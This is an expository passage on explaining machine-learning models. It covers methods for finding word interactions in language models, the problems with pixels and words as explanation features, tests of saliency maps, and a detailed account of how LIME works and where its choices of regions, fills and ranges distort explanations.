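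*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is better evidence than the interaction score because the modified text is still a normal puzzle with no missing words. The evidence would be more convincing with a test that replaced only "pulling" and "lever", since those two words might have been enough.

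### Reducing the number of model calls

Tens of thousands of calls take a lot of computation if the model is large. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical, so if a group of three words matters, smaller groups within it probably matter too. They examined the strongest interactions in 20 examples each from movie reviews and image captions. When they removed one word or image part from a strong interaction, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

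ProxySPEX collects the language model's outputs for random masks, then trains boosted decision trees to predict those outputs from the masks. It extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. There can be thousands of trees, but nobody has to read them. About 200 terms reproduced the output nearly as well as the full set. Trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions because they split on one word at a time. After splitting on a useful word, a tree can split on a second word that changes the first word's effect, and then on a third.

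ProxySPEX reduced running time less than it reduced calls, because training the trees also takes time. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on movie reviews and five times as fast on image captions, where the model was larger.

The method has trouble with interactions that aren't hierarchical. Parity is an example, because no single feature provides a basis for a tree's first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions that contained interactions among five features but none among smaller subsets of those features.

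The same approach works for anything researchers can remove and test. Butler and colleagues used it to find interactions among the 50,000 training images of an image classifier. Some images were redundant, such as near-duplicates that added little to each other. Others helped only in combination, often because together they marked the boundary between two categories. Because removing a training image means training the classifier again, the analysis relied on 300,000 classifiers that other researchers had already trained.

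Thies and colleagues identify two problems with ProxySPEX. It must discard many of the terms in its trees to keep calculation manageable, and it reports the interactions in the trees rather than in the model they imitate. Their alternative, ProxySHAP, also trains boosted trees but extracts the interactions with a faster exact method. It can then estimate what the trees missed and correct for it. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX. It also worked with more than 1,000 features.

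Many of the models in these tests were boosted trees, which may have given ProxySHAP, a tree-based method, an advantage. However, it also did better on other kinds of models, including language and image models.

The correction becomes unreliable for larger interactions. To estimate interactions among up to k of n features, Thies and colleagues recommend using many more samples than n^(k − 1), unless there are fewer than 30 features. With 1,000 features, this means far more than 1,000 model calls for pairs and a million for triples. Without the correction, the method takes much less computation, but any mistakes in the trees remain.

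### Are there really only a few interactions?

All these methods depend on sparsity, the assumption that only a small share of the possible interactions matters. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. Several results support the assumption. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that one input to a language model usually produces between 50 and 150 interactions, and these closely match the model's outputs for a huge number of masks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which studies how further training changes language models, finds that most interactions are close to zero.

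The movie reviews provide less clear evidence. SPEX kept between about 80 and 370 terms, a tiny share of the possible combinations in all but the shortest reviews. But its R² fell from 1.00 to 0.71 as the reviews got longer, so the formula failed to explain 29% of the variation in the longest ones. On a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, R² was between 0.48 and 0.67.

SPEX also kept fewer terms for longer reviews, although we would expect more if it found everything that mattered. This is probably because it sorts the terms into 768 totals regardless of the review's length. If the model's output for a long review depended on thousands of small interactions, SPEX could hardly find them all. The results show that a few dozen terms can account for much of a model's behavior under masking, but the remaining interactions may still be important.

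Sparsity also depends on what counts as a single interaction. Suppose a rule for twenty yes-or-no features holds only when all twenty are true. Inclusion and exclusion gives one interaction for this rule, but the Fourier transform gives over a million terms, each about a millionth in size. Parity, which depends on whether the number of true features is odd or even, has only a constant and one other term in the Fourier transform, but inclusion and exclusion gives more than a million interactions, some of them very large.

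Counts from different papers aren't directly comparable. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* counts combinations in which all the words, or at least one of them, must be present, while SPEX counts Fourier terms. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier version because it doesn't magnify small errors in the outputs, as inclusion and exclusion can. This is a good reason to use it in calculations, but most people wouldn't explain a movie review by saying that "an even number of these four words are visible." SPEX can convert its results into the more familiar kind of interaction, although the converted list may be longer.

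### Reading the results

A list of 200 interactions is long for a human reader, even though it is very short compared with the number of possible interactions. In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts, and those were single concepts rather than combinations. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow and that better visualizations are needed. Butler and colleagues describe interactions as harder to understand than scores for single features.

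Sanchez and Yu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, although Yu co-authored both SPEX and ProxySPEX. They grade interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. They give SPEX a partial grade on three of them, including basic accuracy and relevance. They grade it "unaddressed" on the other two, which are whether different people would understand the results in the same way and whether the results have led to confirmed discoveries. They write that combinations of words remain difficult for researchers to interpret.

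In one of the more encouraging results for SPEX, it often picked out the same sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions that require facts from several documents. But people had not marked how the sentences depended on each other. The comparison therefore shows that SPEX found relevant sentences, but is little evidence of whether it described their interactions correctly.

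Sanchez and Yu give a much better grade to iterative random forests, an older method that looks for features that repeatedly appear together on the paths of many trees. The high grade is not surprising, because their grading system grew out of this method, which Yu helped develop. The method's results are still impressive. In a study of fruit fly embryos, published experiments supported 80% of its 20 highest-ranked pairs of features. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested.

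The biologists had much shorter lists, and their features were genes and proteins that they could name and test one by one. A laboratory can test a proposed interaction between two genes, but an interaction among two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" makes sense only to someone who already knows the trolley problem.

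## Why pixels, words and time steps make poor features for an explanation

An explanation can be short and free of interactions and still be useless if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. "We refused you because you owe more than $10,000" is informative because the applicant knows what debts are. The same sentence about a pixel is not, however simple the model. The argument for this has four premises:

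1. An explanation names features and states what they did to the prediction.
2. To learn anything from it, the reader has to know what each named feature means.
3. The reader can learn this from a column heading only if the feature means the same thing in every case.
4. A column in a lender's table meets this condition, but a pixel in a photograph does not.

If all four are true, explanations in terms of pixels fail even for simple models.

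The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. The pixel at row 40, column 60 may lie on a cat's ear in one photograph and on a curtain in the next. It always records the brightness at that position, so in one sense its meaning is fixed, but readers want to know about the things in the picture. A high value in the debts column, by contrast, means the same kind of thing for every applicant.

### Moving a picture by one pixel

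A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. If we moved the picture one pixel to the right, a person would hardly notice the difference. But each pixel would take the values of its left-hand neighbor, except in the leftmost column, where all 672 values would be new. In a photograph with a lot of texture, this changes nearly every feature. Most of the changes are small because neighboring pixels tend to be similar, but they can be large along edges.

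If we did this to a row of the lender's table, the applicant's income would end up in the debts column, and the row would describe a different applicant or none at all. A number's position in a table determines what it means, but the meaning of a picture depends mostly on how nearby numbers relate to each other, wherever in the picture they are.

Convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position, so they can detect a stroke wherever it occurs. By contrast, an ordinary decision tree tests one fixed pixel at each split.

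### A decision tree for handwritten digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a decision tree trained on them uses tests such as whether the pixel at row 14, column 9 is brighter than 0.3. Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained both decision trees and a convolutional network on these images in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*. *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) and *Tree in Tree* (Zhu and Shoaran, 2021) also report the sizes of trees trained on MNIST.

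| Model | Size | Accuracy on new digits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | depth 6 | 66–68% | Liu and colleagues |
| Decision tree | depth 10 | 84.5% | Liu and colleagues |
| Decision tree | no depth limit | 87.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Decision tree, pruned | about 800–900 leaves | 88.0% | Zharmagambetov and colleagues |
| Decision tree, tuned for accuracy | about 1,100 questions | 88.6% | Zhu and Shoaran |
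| Convolutional network | four layers with weights | 99.25% | Liu and colleagues |

The best of these trees gets about one digit in nine wrong, while the network gets fewer than one in a hundred wrong.

A single path is short enough to read. Zhu and Shoaran found that paths through a tree with 1,000 questions averaged about twelve questions. A path to "seven" might require ink at row 8, column 11, no ink at row 15, column 9, ink at row 20, column 13, and so on for nine more pixels. Anyone can check these conditions against the image. But they don't describe a bar across the top with a slanting stroke below it, and a person who had never seen a seven could not learn from them what one looks like.

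The other paths don't help either. With 800 to 900 leaves for ten digits, each digit has 80 to 90 leaves on average. Each leaf for "seven" covers one way some sevens happened to fall on the grid.

This is also one reason the trees are so large. Detecting a two-pixel stroke that can appear in any of ten separate places is another case of the rule for ten pairs, which needs a tree with at least 1,023 questions.

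Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a decision tree, a set of boosted trees and a convolutional network on 20,000 of the MNIST images. They used SHAP to measure how much each pixel contributed to the predictions, and the most useful pixels differed among the three models. When they trained the same kinds of model on a table of data on Alzheimer's patients, all three relied most on the same column, a score from interviews about the patient's cognition. The comparison favors the table, because the score measures nearly the same thing as the diagnosis the models had to predict.

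The network was the most accurate of the three models on the digits, but its SHAP values separated the digits less clearly than those of the boosted trees. Lin and Fukuyama think this is because the same stroke covers different pixels in different images, so the values for two images of the same digit don't match pixel for pixel. They did not test this separately, but it is consistent with the network detecting strokes while SHAP assigns values only to individual pixels.

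Trees can do better if each question combines many pixels. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) reports 94.5% accuracy for one such tree, and 96.8% when it was also trained on a neural network's predictions. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes another with about 95% accuracy, whose weights show the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 9.

Pixels can therefore be part of a readable explanation, but MNIST makes this unusually easy. Its digits are centered and similar in size, so each pixel has at least a rough meaning, such as "near the top of the digit". The strokes are also visible only when the weights are displayed as a picture, and most people could not interpret the same weights in a list.

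### Words

Words are better features than pixels because they mean something on their own. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes the presence or absence of words as a natural way to explain text to people. How well this works depends on how the model represents the text.

Text has the same problem as images if the features are positions, such as "the fifth word of the email". Adding "Hello" at the beginning moves all the original words one place later.

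A "bag of words" avoids this by using one feature for each word in the vocabulary, such as "the email contains 'refund'". But it ignores word order, so "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" have identical features. Sokol and Flach note that groups of adjacent words can preserve some of the order. However, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs.

Negation causes a similar problem, as in the review that praised an actress with "never fails to impress". If an explanation only marks "fails" as important, the reader has to go back to the sentence to find out what the word meant there.

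Some words also have several senses. A customer can pay interest on a loan or show interest in one, so the feature "contains 'interest'" means different things in different emails, much as a pixel does in different pictures.

Neural networks usually replace each word with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network learns in training. People can read the word but not the numbers, since nobody decided what the 212th number, for example, should stand for, and it may not stand for anything. Suppose a word has the embedding (3, 4) and the model's next step multiplies these numbers by the weights 1 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. If we rotate both pairs by a quarter turn, the embedding becomes (−4, 3) and the weights become −2 and 1, but the total is still 8 + 3 = 11. We could rotate the weights and every word's embedding this way without changing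 any prediction, even though the numbers in the embeddings would be different.

### Time steps

Heart monitor recordings differ in length, so if each reading is a feature, the 5,000th feature exists for some patients and not for others. A developer can cut long recordings or pad short ones with blanks, but a reading's position still has no fixed meaning, because an irregular heartbeat might occur at reading 90 in one recording and at reading 4,000 in another. The decision trees that memorized DNA letters position by position failed for the same reason.

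*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* shows how little a single time step can reveal. Its experiment used generated curves of 200 points, each with a hidden peak or valley that was 30 points long and began at a random time. A simulated AI classified each curve by its peak or valley alone. Any given point was part of the peak or valley in at most about one curve in six. In the other curves, its value did not affect the classification.

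### Do heat maps show that pixels work?

The most obvious objection to this argument is that people often use heat maps, and many of these maps look convincing. A heat map, or saliency map, colors each part of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output.

A viewer has to recognize what is in the picture to understand a heat map. If we printed the same explanation as a list of 50,176 pixel positions with a number beside each, nobody could understand it. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how a person might read the heat map for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices the large red area in the middle, then uses background knowledge to interpret it.

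The map shows which pixels were important, but not what made them important. If the red area covers the side of the fish, the network may have responded to the fish's color, scales or outline. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that researchers don't agree on which question such a map should answer. It could answer "Why husky?" or "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", but most existing measures of quality cover only the first kind of question.

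A poor heat map can seem useful because people are good at recognizing objects themselves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a study by Nguyen and others in which people often classified images correctly even though the heat maps highlighted the wrong places. They may have done so just by looking at the pictures.

The experiment with peaks and valleys removed this advantage, because its 200 participants knew nothing about the curves in advance. The heat map showed where the event was, but people had to work out for themselves that the difference between peaks and valleys mattered. The 51 people who saw fully correct maps predicted the AI's answer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A perfect score may not have been possible, because some curves were ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule. Afterwards, only 14 of the 51 could name the pattern, and 31 named a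 wrong one.

### Tests of heat maps

The best-known tests check whether a map depends on the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two that Adebayo and others proposed. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change, because the model no longer contains the same knowledge. Guided backpropagation, which produces sharp, attractive maps, failed the first test. A map can look sensible just because it traces the outlines of objects, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes, and those outlines have nothing to do with the model's decision.

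These tests help rule out bad methods, but a method can pass both and still produce uninformative maps. Failures also need careful interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites work by Binder and others showing that maps from before and after randomization can get misleadingly high similarity scores, because a randomized network preserves some of the image's structure.

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used data generated by logical rules, so they knew which inputs each classification required. Every saliency method they analyzed missed some necessary information in at least some scenarios.

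In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a test closer to practical use. They trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then evaluated them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the site and the network, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false alarms.

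One test used 520 findings that radiologists had outlined. For the better network, the hottest point on the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time. When other radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, their point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The maps may still be right, since a network may have based its prediction on some other part of the image.

Chapagai and colleagues mainly tested whether the maps could reveal false alarms. They measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest, reasoning that a correct prediction should have a more plausible map. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other at the original hospital, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. Combining the measure with confidence hardly helped. The results rule out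 an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site for a detector calibrated at the original hospital.

In Hanoi, one network's maps contained some information about errors, with a score of 0.62. But the relationship was the reverse of the one at the original hospital, so including the maps made the detector worse.

The maps in this study had passed the test with random weights, so they depended on what the networks had learned. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the chest, just as a correct alarm does. If a harmless shadow in the lung resembles a tumor, the map will highlight the shadow, and a doctor still won't know whether the network was right. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, though, and the study did not test whether radiologists could learn more by looking at the maps.

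Some evidence favors heat maps. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a small study in which experts who saw heat maps along with other explanations were 81.7% accurate, while those who saw only the other explanations were 75% accurate. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Heat maps are probably most useful when the location alone reveals a problem. If a network predicts pneumonia and the map highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, we can see that something is wrong without knowing what the network detected there.

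### Images with stable features and tables without them

Some images and sequences have features with stable meanings. Researchers often align brain scans to a common template, so each position corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. The match is imperfect because brains differ in shape and a tumor can push tissue aside. In an infrared spectrum, each position corresponds to a particular frequency of light, and strong absorption in a certain range indicates a certain kind of chemical bond. In records of a household's electricity use, the 6 p.m. time step means the same thing every day. Researchers can use any of these features directly in an explanation.

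Conversely, some tables have columns that nobody can interpret, as in the loan tree with codes instead of column names. Heavily engineered features can be just as opaque. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton mentions medical data on which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability. An ordinary column can also mean different things in different rows without anyone noticing, for example if one branch of a bank records monthly income and another yearly.

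Zharmagambetov and colleagues provide a good example of an unreadable table. They trained trees on MNIST pixels and, separately, on 800 numbers that a small neural network had computed from each image. The same algorithm scored 88.0% with the pixels and 93.3% with the computed features, which also produced trees with about half as many leaves. But these features have no names, so a question such as "Is feature 212 above 0.4?" is even less informative to a reader than a question about a pixel.

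| | Stable meaning | No stable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Tables** | Age, debts, blood pressure | Anonymous codes, unnamed outputs of a neural network |
| **Images, text and sequences** | Positions in aligned scans, frequencies in a spectrum, electricity use at 6 p.m. | Pixels in ordinary photographs, word positions, readings in recordings that start at arbitrary times |

An explanation therefore needs features that keep the same meaning from one case to the next. Most tables have such features and most photographs, texts and recordings do not, though there are exceptions. To check a feature, we can write a heading for it and ask whether a reader would learn something useful from that heading about the next hundred cases. They would from "debts in dollars", but not from "brightness at row 40, column 60" unless someone had aligned the pictures first.

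## Deriving readable features for images and text

An explanation doesn't have to use the same features as the model. A neural network may need 150,528 pixel values to recognize a fish, but an explanation of its prediction for one photograph can refer to parts of that photograph, such as the patch that shows the fin. LIME, the local surrogate method from 2016, uses separate features for the explanation in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues call these features an interpretable representation. It divides one input into parts that people can recognize and marks each part as present (1) or absent (0).

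In a text, the parts are usually words. In an image, they are superpixels, which are connected regions of pixels that a standard algorithm groups by color and position.

Superpixels, like pixels, have no stable meaning from one photograph to the next, but LIME uses them to explain only one photograph at a time, and the reader can see what each one covers. Sokol and Flach note that such a representation is valid only for the input it came from. Nobody can compare two photographs region by region, or average the explanations of a hundred photographs to find out what the network does in general.

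### How LIME works

To explain one prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

1. **Divide the input into parts.** The original text or image becomes a list of ones, with one entry for each word or region.
2. **Switch off some parts at random.** LIME randomly chooses how many parts to keep and which ones. The result is a mask, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.
3. **Query the model.** LIME turns each mask back into a real input by deleting the missing words or painting over the missing regions. It then records the model's prediction.
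4. **Weight the samples by closeness.** Versions that resemble the original count for more.
5. **Fit a short linear model.** The model predicts the recorded outputs from the masks, and its weights are the explanation.

The explanation of an input x is the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all the samples, and

- z′ is a mask, and z is the altered text or image that the mask produces;
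- f(z) is the model's output for the altered input, such as the probability it gives to "fish";
- g(z′) is the surrogate's estimate of that output, a constant plus the weights of the parts that are present;
- πₓ(z) is the weight of the sample, equal to exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered input and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance;
- Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts and infinite if it uses more, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation.

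The model f receives the altered input with all its pixels or word embeddings, while the surrogate g receives only ones and zeros. LIME can therefore explain any model it can query. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses K parts with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. It then fits the weights of those parts by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of new posts correctly, but LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw only the accuracy would have had no reason to suspect this.

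### A linear explanation of "not bad"

Suppose a model scores how positive a review is from 0 to 1, and the review is "not bad". With two words there are only four masks, so LIME can try them all. The table gives invented scores for each mask and the best linear fit with all four samples weighted equally.

| Words left | Model's score | Linear fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.575 | +0.225 |
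| "not" | 0.3 | 0.525 | −0.225 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 | −0.225 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.275 | +0.225 |

The weight of "not" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

(0.8 + 0.3)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25

In the same way, "bad" gets 0.05. The explanation is therefore that "not" makes the review more positive and "bad" hardly matters.

The word "bad" strongly affects the score, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 without "not" and raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 with "not". The linear model can only give "bad" the average of these two effects, −0.4 and +0.5. Because it omits the interaction between the words, it misses every score by 0.225.

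Weighting the samples by their closeness to the original review changes the answer but doesn't solve the problem. If the original has weight 1, each one-word version ½ and the empty version ¼, then "not" gets an importance of 0.4 and "bad" gets 0.2. If the empty version has almost no weight and the original has far more than the rest, the importances approach 0.7 and 0.5, the amounts the score falls when we delete each word from the full review. The importance of "bad" can therefore range from 0.05 to 0.5, depending on a setting that most readers of the explanation will never see.

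Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is highly nonlinear even near the input may have no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing the result to the user. With equal weights, the fit for "not bad" accounts for only 24% of the variation in the scores, which would be a useful warning.

We could also treat "not bad" as a single part. Its weight would then be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, with no error, but the explanation would no longer contain any information about the separate words. How we divide the input therefore partly determines what we can learn from the explanation.

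### Choosing the regions of an image

Text can be split into words at the spaces, but an image has no such natural divisions. The usual superpixel algorithms group pixels by color and position, and the resulting regions need not match anything a person would name.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how much the choice of regions matters. They trained a neural network to sort scanned documents into sixteen categories, then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared regions from Quickshift and SLIC, two common superpixel algorithms, with boxes around text found by a text-recognition program and with a plain grid that ignored the page's content.

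LIME was run repeatedly on the same documents to measure how well the rankings of the regions agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. R² measured how well the linear model imitated the network. The insertion score starts with a masked page and reveals the regions in order of importance, so a high score means that the network quickly became confident. The deletion score hides the regions in the same order, so a low score is better.

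| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did better than superpixels on all four measures, and Telnoff and colleagues conclude that regions should match the document's structure. This is sensible for readers, because a line of text is easier to understand than an irregular patch. But the most consistent explanations came from sixteen equal squares unrelated to the document's structure, so at least some of the improvement must have another cause.

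The most likely cause of the instability is the number of regions. A linear model for sixteen squares estimates sixteen weights and a constant, while one for hundreds of regions has to estimate hundreds of numbers from the same samples. Telnoff and colleagues found that agreement fell as the number of regions grew, and that finer grids were less stable than SLIC even when the grids left the text boxes intact.

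The insertion scores also depend on what happens to the rest of the page. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the same text boxes but added everything outside them as one extra region, the score fell from 0.764 to 0.179. Even the text boxes left over 40% of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained.

Regions can also hide what the model relies on. Many of the scans in this dataset carry identification codes that differ between categories, and earlier research found that networks use them as a shortcut. Superpixels often merge these small codes with the blank paper around them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand and found that, with text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

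This comparison is somewhat unfair to SLIC because it covers only the documents in which the text boxes picked out the code, so it leaves out any cases where SLIC found the code and the text boxes missed it. Still, an analyst who looked only at the top few SLIC regions would have missed the shortcut in 10 of 15 documents.

Some properties belong to an image as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the entire picture, so a list of present and absent regions can't explain the prediction.

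### Why explanations change

Two runs of LIME on the same input can give different explanations because the masks are random. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that the surrogate's training data changes with each run unless the user fixes the random seed. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but the explanation still depends on the masks that seed produces.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to this kind of noise because it gives distant samples less weight. The document study suggests this robustness depends on the regions. Telnoff and colleagues tried up to 8,000 samples per explanation. Agreement rose with more samples, but much more slowly when there were many regions. Each sample also requires a call to the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

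Explanations can also change when the image changes slightly, even if the prediction doesn't. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) compared 70 ordinary photographs with versions distorted by blur, noise, fog or other effects. They kept only the pairs where the network's two most likely answers stayed the same. The explanations still often differed, partly because the distortions blurred or moved the edges that the superpixel algorithm follows, so it divided the image differently.

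To reduce this problem, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez changed how LIME measures closeness. By default, LIME's software compares masks, so hiding a patch of empty sky counts as much as hiding a face. They instead used measures that estimate how different two images look to a person. On average, this reduced the difference between the explanations of the clear and distorted images by more than a third, although the results varied widely. The change makes explanations more stable but not necessarily more faithful, since even a method that always highlighted the center of the picture would be perfectly stable.

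### What should replace a hidden region?

LIME's masks treat parts of an input as absent, but it isn't obvious what absence means for an image. A network needs a value for every pixel, so masked pixels must still be given some value.

A common way to hide a region of an image is to fill it with its average color. Sokol and Flach tried this on a photograph of a husky that a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when they filled every region but one with its average color, but it fell to 9% when they filled the same regions with black.

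For the same network and photograph, hiding almost the whole picture lowers the probability by only six percentage points with the first fill but by 74 with the second. LIME would therefore assign most regions little importance with the first fill, and would divide the 74-point drop among the regions with the second.

The average color works poorly because neighboring pixels tend to be similar. If a region is small or out of focus, its average color looks much like the original, and the dog is still recognizable in the resulting coarse mosaic. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, give slightly different figures for the husky: 84% for the intact picture, 78% with average colors and 15% with black. They also filled each region with a different random color, which left a probability of 56% because the borders between the regions still traced the dog's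 outline.

In a larger experiment, they divided photographs into 5 to 40 regions and hid more and more of the regions, using eleven ways of choosing the color that covered them. The average color was consistently the worst at removing information, and it did worse relative to the others as the number of regions grew. The other ten, which included black, white, pink and random colors, gave similar results on average.

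A color that is neutral on average across many photographs may not be neutral for a particular one. White does not hide snow well, and blue may suggest sky or water. Sokol and Flach therefore recommend checking the fill color for each dataset and sometimes for each image.

They also question a well-known demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If LIME fills a patch of snow with its average color, the off-white patch still looks like snow. This is a good reason to distrust explanations of snowy pictures in general, but it should make LIME understate the importance of snow, and in the demonstration LIME marked the snow as important. The original paper also describes hidden regions as "grayed out", and gray patches would look much less like snow.

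A stronger fill also has a drawback, because few real photographs contain large black patches with jagged edges. Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, argue that LIME trains its surrogate on images that the network would probably never encounter. The network's outputs for such images may reveal little about how it handled the original. The Quickshift results for documents might be an example. Both the insertion and deletion scores were very low, so the network seems to have been confident only when nearly the whole page was visible, regardless of which regions were added or removed first.

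Removing a feature is better defined for text than for images. Deleting a word from a review leaves a shorter review, which a text classifier can still process because it accepts inputs of different lengths. Sokol and Flach note that this advantage comes from the models rather than from the representation. An image network that accepted missing pixels would have it too.

Deleting a word can reverse a text's meaning, as when the review "not bad" loses "not", and many other deletions leave ungrammatical text that the model may never have seen in training. If LIME has one feature for each distinct word, it also has to delete every occurrence of a word at once, even if only one mattered. Some methods, including SPEX, replace words with a placeholder instead, which again raises the question of what a neutral replacement is.

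### Turning table columns into ranges

People can usually understand the columns of a lender's table as they are. But LIME's masks require features that can be switched on or off, and an applicant's income can't be.

One solution is to count a feature as present only if its value exactly matches the one in the case being explained. This suits categories such as "has a guarantor", but not quantities. If the food being explained contains 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams, foods with 69, 0 and 100 grams would all lack the feature. People are more likely to think of the food as "high in sugar". LIME therefore usually divides each numerical column into ranges. If the ranges are below 40, 40 to 80, and above 80, the feature is present in any food with 40 to 80 grams.

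This makes explanations shorter and often more natural, but it loses information. Differences within a range disappear, so 41 and 79 grams count as the same. All the other ranges also merge into one, so "absent" can mean either much less sugar or much more.

The second loss can seriously distort an explanation. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than $40,000, approves half of those who earn between $40,000 and $60,000, and approves everyone above that. To explain the result for an applicant who earns $50,000, LIME compares people inside the applicant's income range with people outside it. If it samples as many people below the range as above it, half of those outside the range get a loan, the same share as inside it. LIME therefore gives income a weight of zero, although the lender's decisions depend on income more than anything else.

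The result also depends on whom LIME samples. If three quarters of the people outside the $40,000 to $60,000 range earn less than $40,000, only 25% of the people outside it get a loan, and being in the range appears to raise the chance of approval by 25 percentage points. If three quarters earn more than $60,000, being in the range appears to lower the chance by 25 points. Sokol and Flach derive the same kind of dependence for tables with two numerical columns. They warn that someone could manipulate an explanation by changing the sample, without changing the model.

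Ranges add more randomness. A mask for a text produces one particular text, but a mask in which income is "absent" doesn't determine an income, so LIME has to choose one of the other ranges at random and then draw a number from it. Sokol and Flach suggest avoiding this step by sampling ordinary rows first and then converting them into ranges.

The position of the boundaries also matters. LIME usually divides a column into quartiles, each containing a quarter of the values, regardless of where the model's predictions change. A decision tree can instead place the boundaries where the outcomes differ. Sokol and Flach found that a tree with 80 leaves divided a table of Boston house prices into more uniform groups than 441 boxes made from quartiles. On a table of diabetes patients, a tree with 224 leaves did better than 428 boxes. These tests used the real outcomes in the tables, but the same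 procedure would work with a model's predictions.

### Better regions, fills and surrogates

Several research groups have tried to improve individual steps of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, sorts them by the part of the method they change and the problem they address. Choosing a variant is difficult because, as Telnoff and colleagues point out, studies measure the quality of explanations in different ways and have no common test.

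One idea is to use whole objects as regions. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) replaces the superpixel algorithm with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects, and compares it with four conventional algorithms on 100 images. The researchers adjusted the conventional algorithms to produce about as many regions as Segment Anything. This precaution is important because the document study suggests that a method can look better just because it produces fewer regions.

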